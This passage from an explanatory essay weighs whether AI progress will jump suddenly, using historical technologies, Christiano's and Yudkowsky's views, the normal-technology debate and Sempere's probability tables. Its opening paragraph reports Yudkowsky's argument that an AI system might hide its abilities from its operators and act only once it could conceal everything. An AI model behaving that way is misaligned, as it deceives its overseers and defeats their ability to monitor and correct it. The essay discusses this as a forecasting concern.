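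Forecasters could have anticipated the Atlantic flight by tracking the range of planes, but AI may be harder to track. Yudkowsky argues that an AI system able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would wait to act, because its operators would notice the rest, while a system sure it could hide everything might go ahead. A small gain in ability would then cause a sudden change in behaviour. The historical cases are not much help here, because none of them involved a technology that could hide its abilities.

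Secrecy affects how much a jump surprises outsiders more than it affects the size of the jump. The Manhattan Project hid the bomb from the public, but the size of the jump came from physics. If a company released nothing for two years while progressing at the industry's usual pace, its next model would look about two years ahead of its last release but no better than its rivals' latest. Secret work could still eliminate some of the poor first versions that usually give people warning. Korzekwa suggests that a multi-billion-dollar government project could produce a new AI ability whose first version is already a major global risk, much as the Manhattan Project produced a usable weapon.

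Large existing investment is a reason to expect fewer jumps, because it leaves less room for a sudden increase in effort. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100 billion over AI's entire history to $1 trillion in a single year. Particle accelerators and telecommunications received heavy investment and had no ten-year jumps. But shipping companies had also spent heavily on speed before a plane outpaced their liners, so heavy spending on one method does little to rule out a jump from another.

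That example exposes a weakness in Christiano's theory, whose predictions depend on where we draw the boundaries of a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but many had worked on balloons and airships. If a small team made a breakthrough in AI, someone could say afterwards that its approach had been neglected. Christiano answers that new methods usually start out worse than the old ones and attract attention before they overtake them. Steamships fit this pattern, but planes on the Atlantic route didn't.

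### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), and argue that its effects will take decades to spread through the economy. They separate advances in AI methods from the products that people build with them and from the adoption of those products. Even if methods improve quickly, adoption can be slow because companies have to reorganise their work, and hospitals and other safety-critical users have good reasons to be cautious. The slow electrification of factories is a precedent for this delay.

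In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that people are already adopting AI unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers to approve it. AI research may also face fewer delays than the rest of the economy, because the companies that build the models can use them immediately. METR's findings at Anthropic support this reply. But Naam's comparison of benchmarks with real work in 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since models did much worse on the work than their test scores implied.

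The two camps agree on a good deal. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they jointly wrote that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were developed and deployed in the near future. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether such systems will arrive soon. The history of electricity can't settle that, because a technology's abilities can jump even if people adopt it slowly. Yudkowsky also expects institutions to hold AI back, but concludes that there will be no warning in the economy.

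### How the answer changes with the comparison

Sempere used the historical record to make a forecast for AI. He started with a chance of about 10% that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, then raised it to 30% for AI. If AI does have such a jump, he put the chance at about 2% a year. He said he was relying on his experience as a forecaster rather than a principled method, and that more thought might change the estimate substantially. He also said the estimate might apply only while humans do the research.

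| | Starting estimate | Adjusted for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever having a large, robust jump | 10% | 30% |
| Yearly chance if there is one | 1% | 2% |
| Overall yearly chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Chance within ten years | 1% | 5.5% |

Raising the probability of a jump in AI from 10% to 30% would require evidence that is almost four times as likely if AI is going to jump as if it isn't. Sempere mentioned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, as a possible jump. It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 17 billion in the largest model four months earlier and 1.5 billion in GPT-2 the year before. At the rate of growth between those two earlier models, GPT-3 was only seven or eight months early. Commenters added that its accuracy at predicting text followed the existing trend for the resources used. GPT-3 therefore seems too weak as evidence to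 justify the whole increase.

The starting estimate depends on which technologies we compare AI with.

| Comparison group | Cases with a large, clear jump | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere's 50 technologies | about 8% to 10% | Relies on quick judgments |
| AI Impacts' 38 trends | 32% | Researchers looked for jumps |
| Chess and image-recognition software | 0 of 2 | Far too few cases |
| Accelerators and telecommunications | 0 of 6 trends | Only two fields |

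We can learn almost nothing from the two software cases, neither of which had a jump, because even if 78% of such trends had jumps, two picked at random would both lack one about 5% of the time. The estimate for heavily funded technologies depends on which cases belong in the group. It is one in seven (14%) if we add explosives, and two in eight (25%) if we also add transatlantic passenger travel. Explosives belong in the group if we count the Manhattan Project's spending, but perhaps not if we count only what governments spent before they knew a bomb was possible.

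The event being forecast matters even more. Sempere's 30% might apply to a slow-moving measure, such as the exponent in an algorithm's running time, where even a tiny improvement can be centuries ahead of trend. It can't sensibly refer to the Epoch Capabilities Index, where progress is so fast that a jump of even ten years' progress is almost impossible.

Smaller departures from trend are much more likely, and AI has already had some. Christiano's one-in-three estimate is about world output rather than AI progress. It is the chance that output will double in one year without first doubling over four years. This could happen even if AI progress were fast but smooth for several years, if companies were slow to use AI and then adopted it all at once. AI could also jump ahead of its trend while output stayed on trend for years, if regulation or a shortage of chips kept people from using the new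 system.
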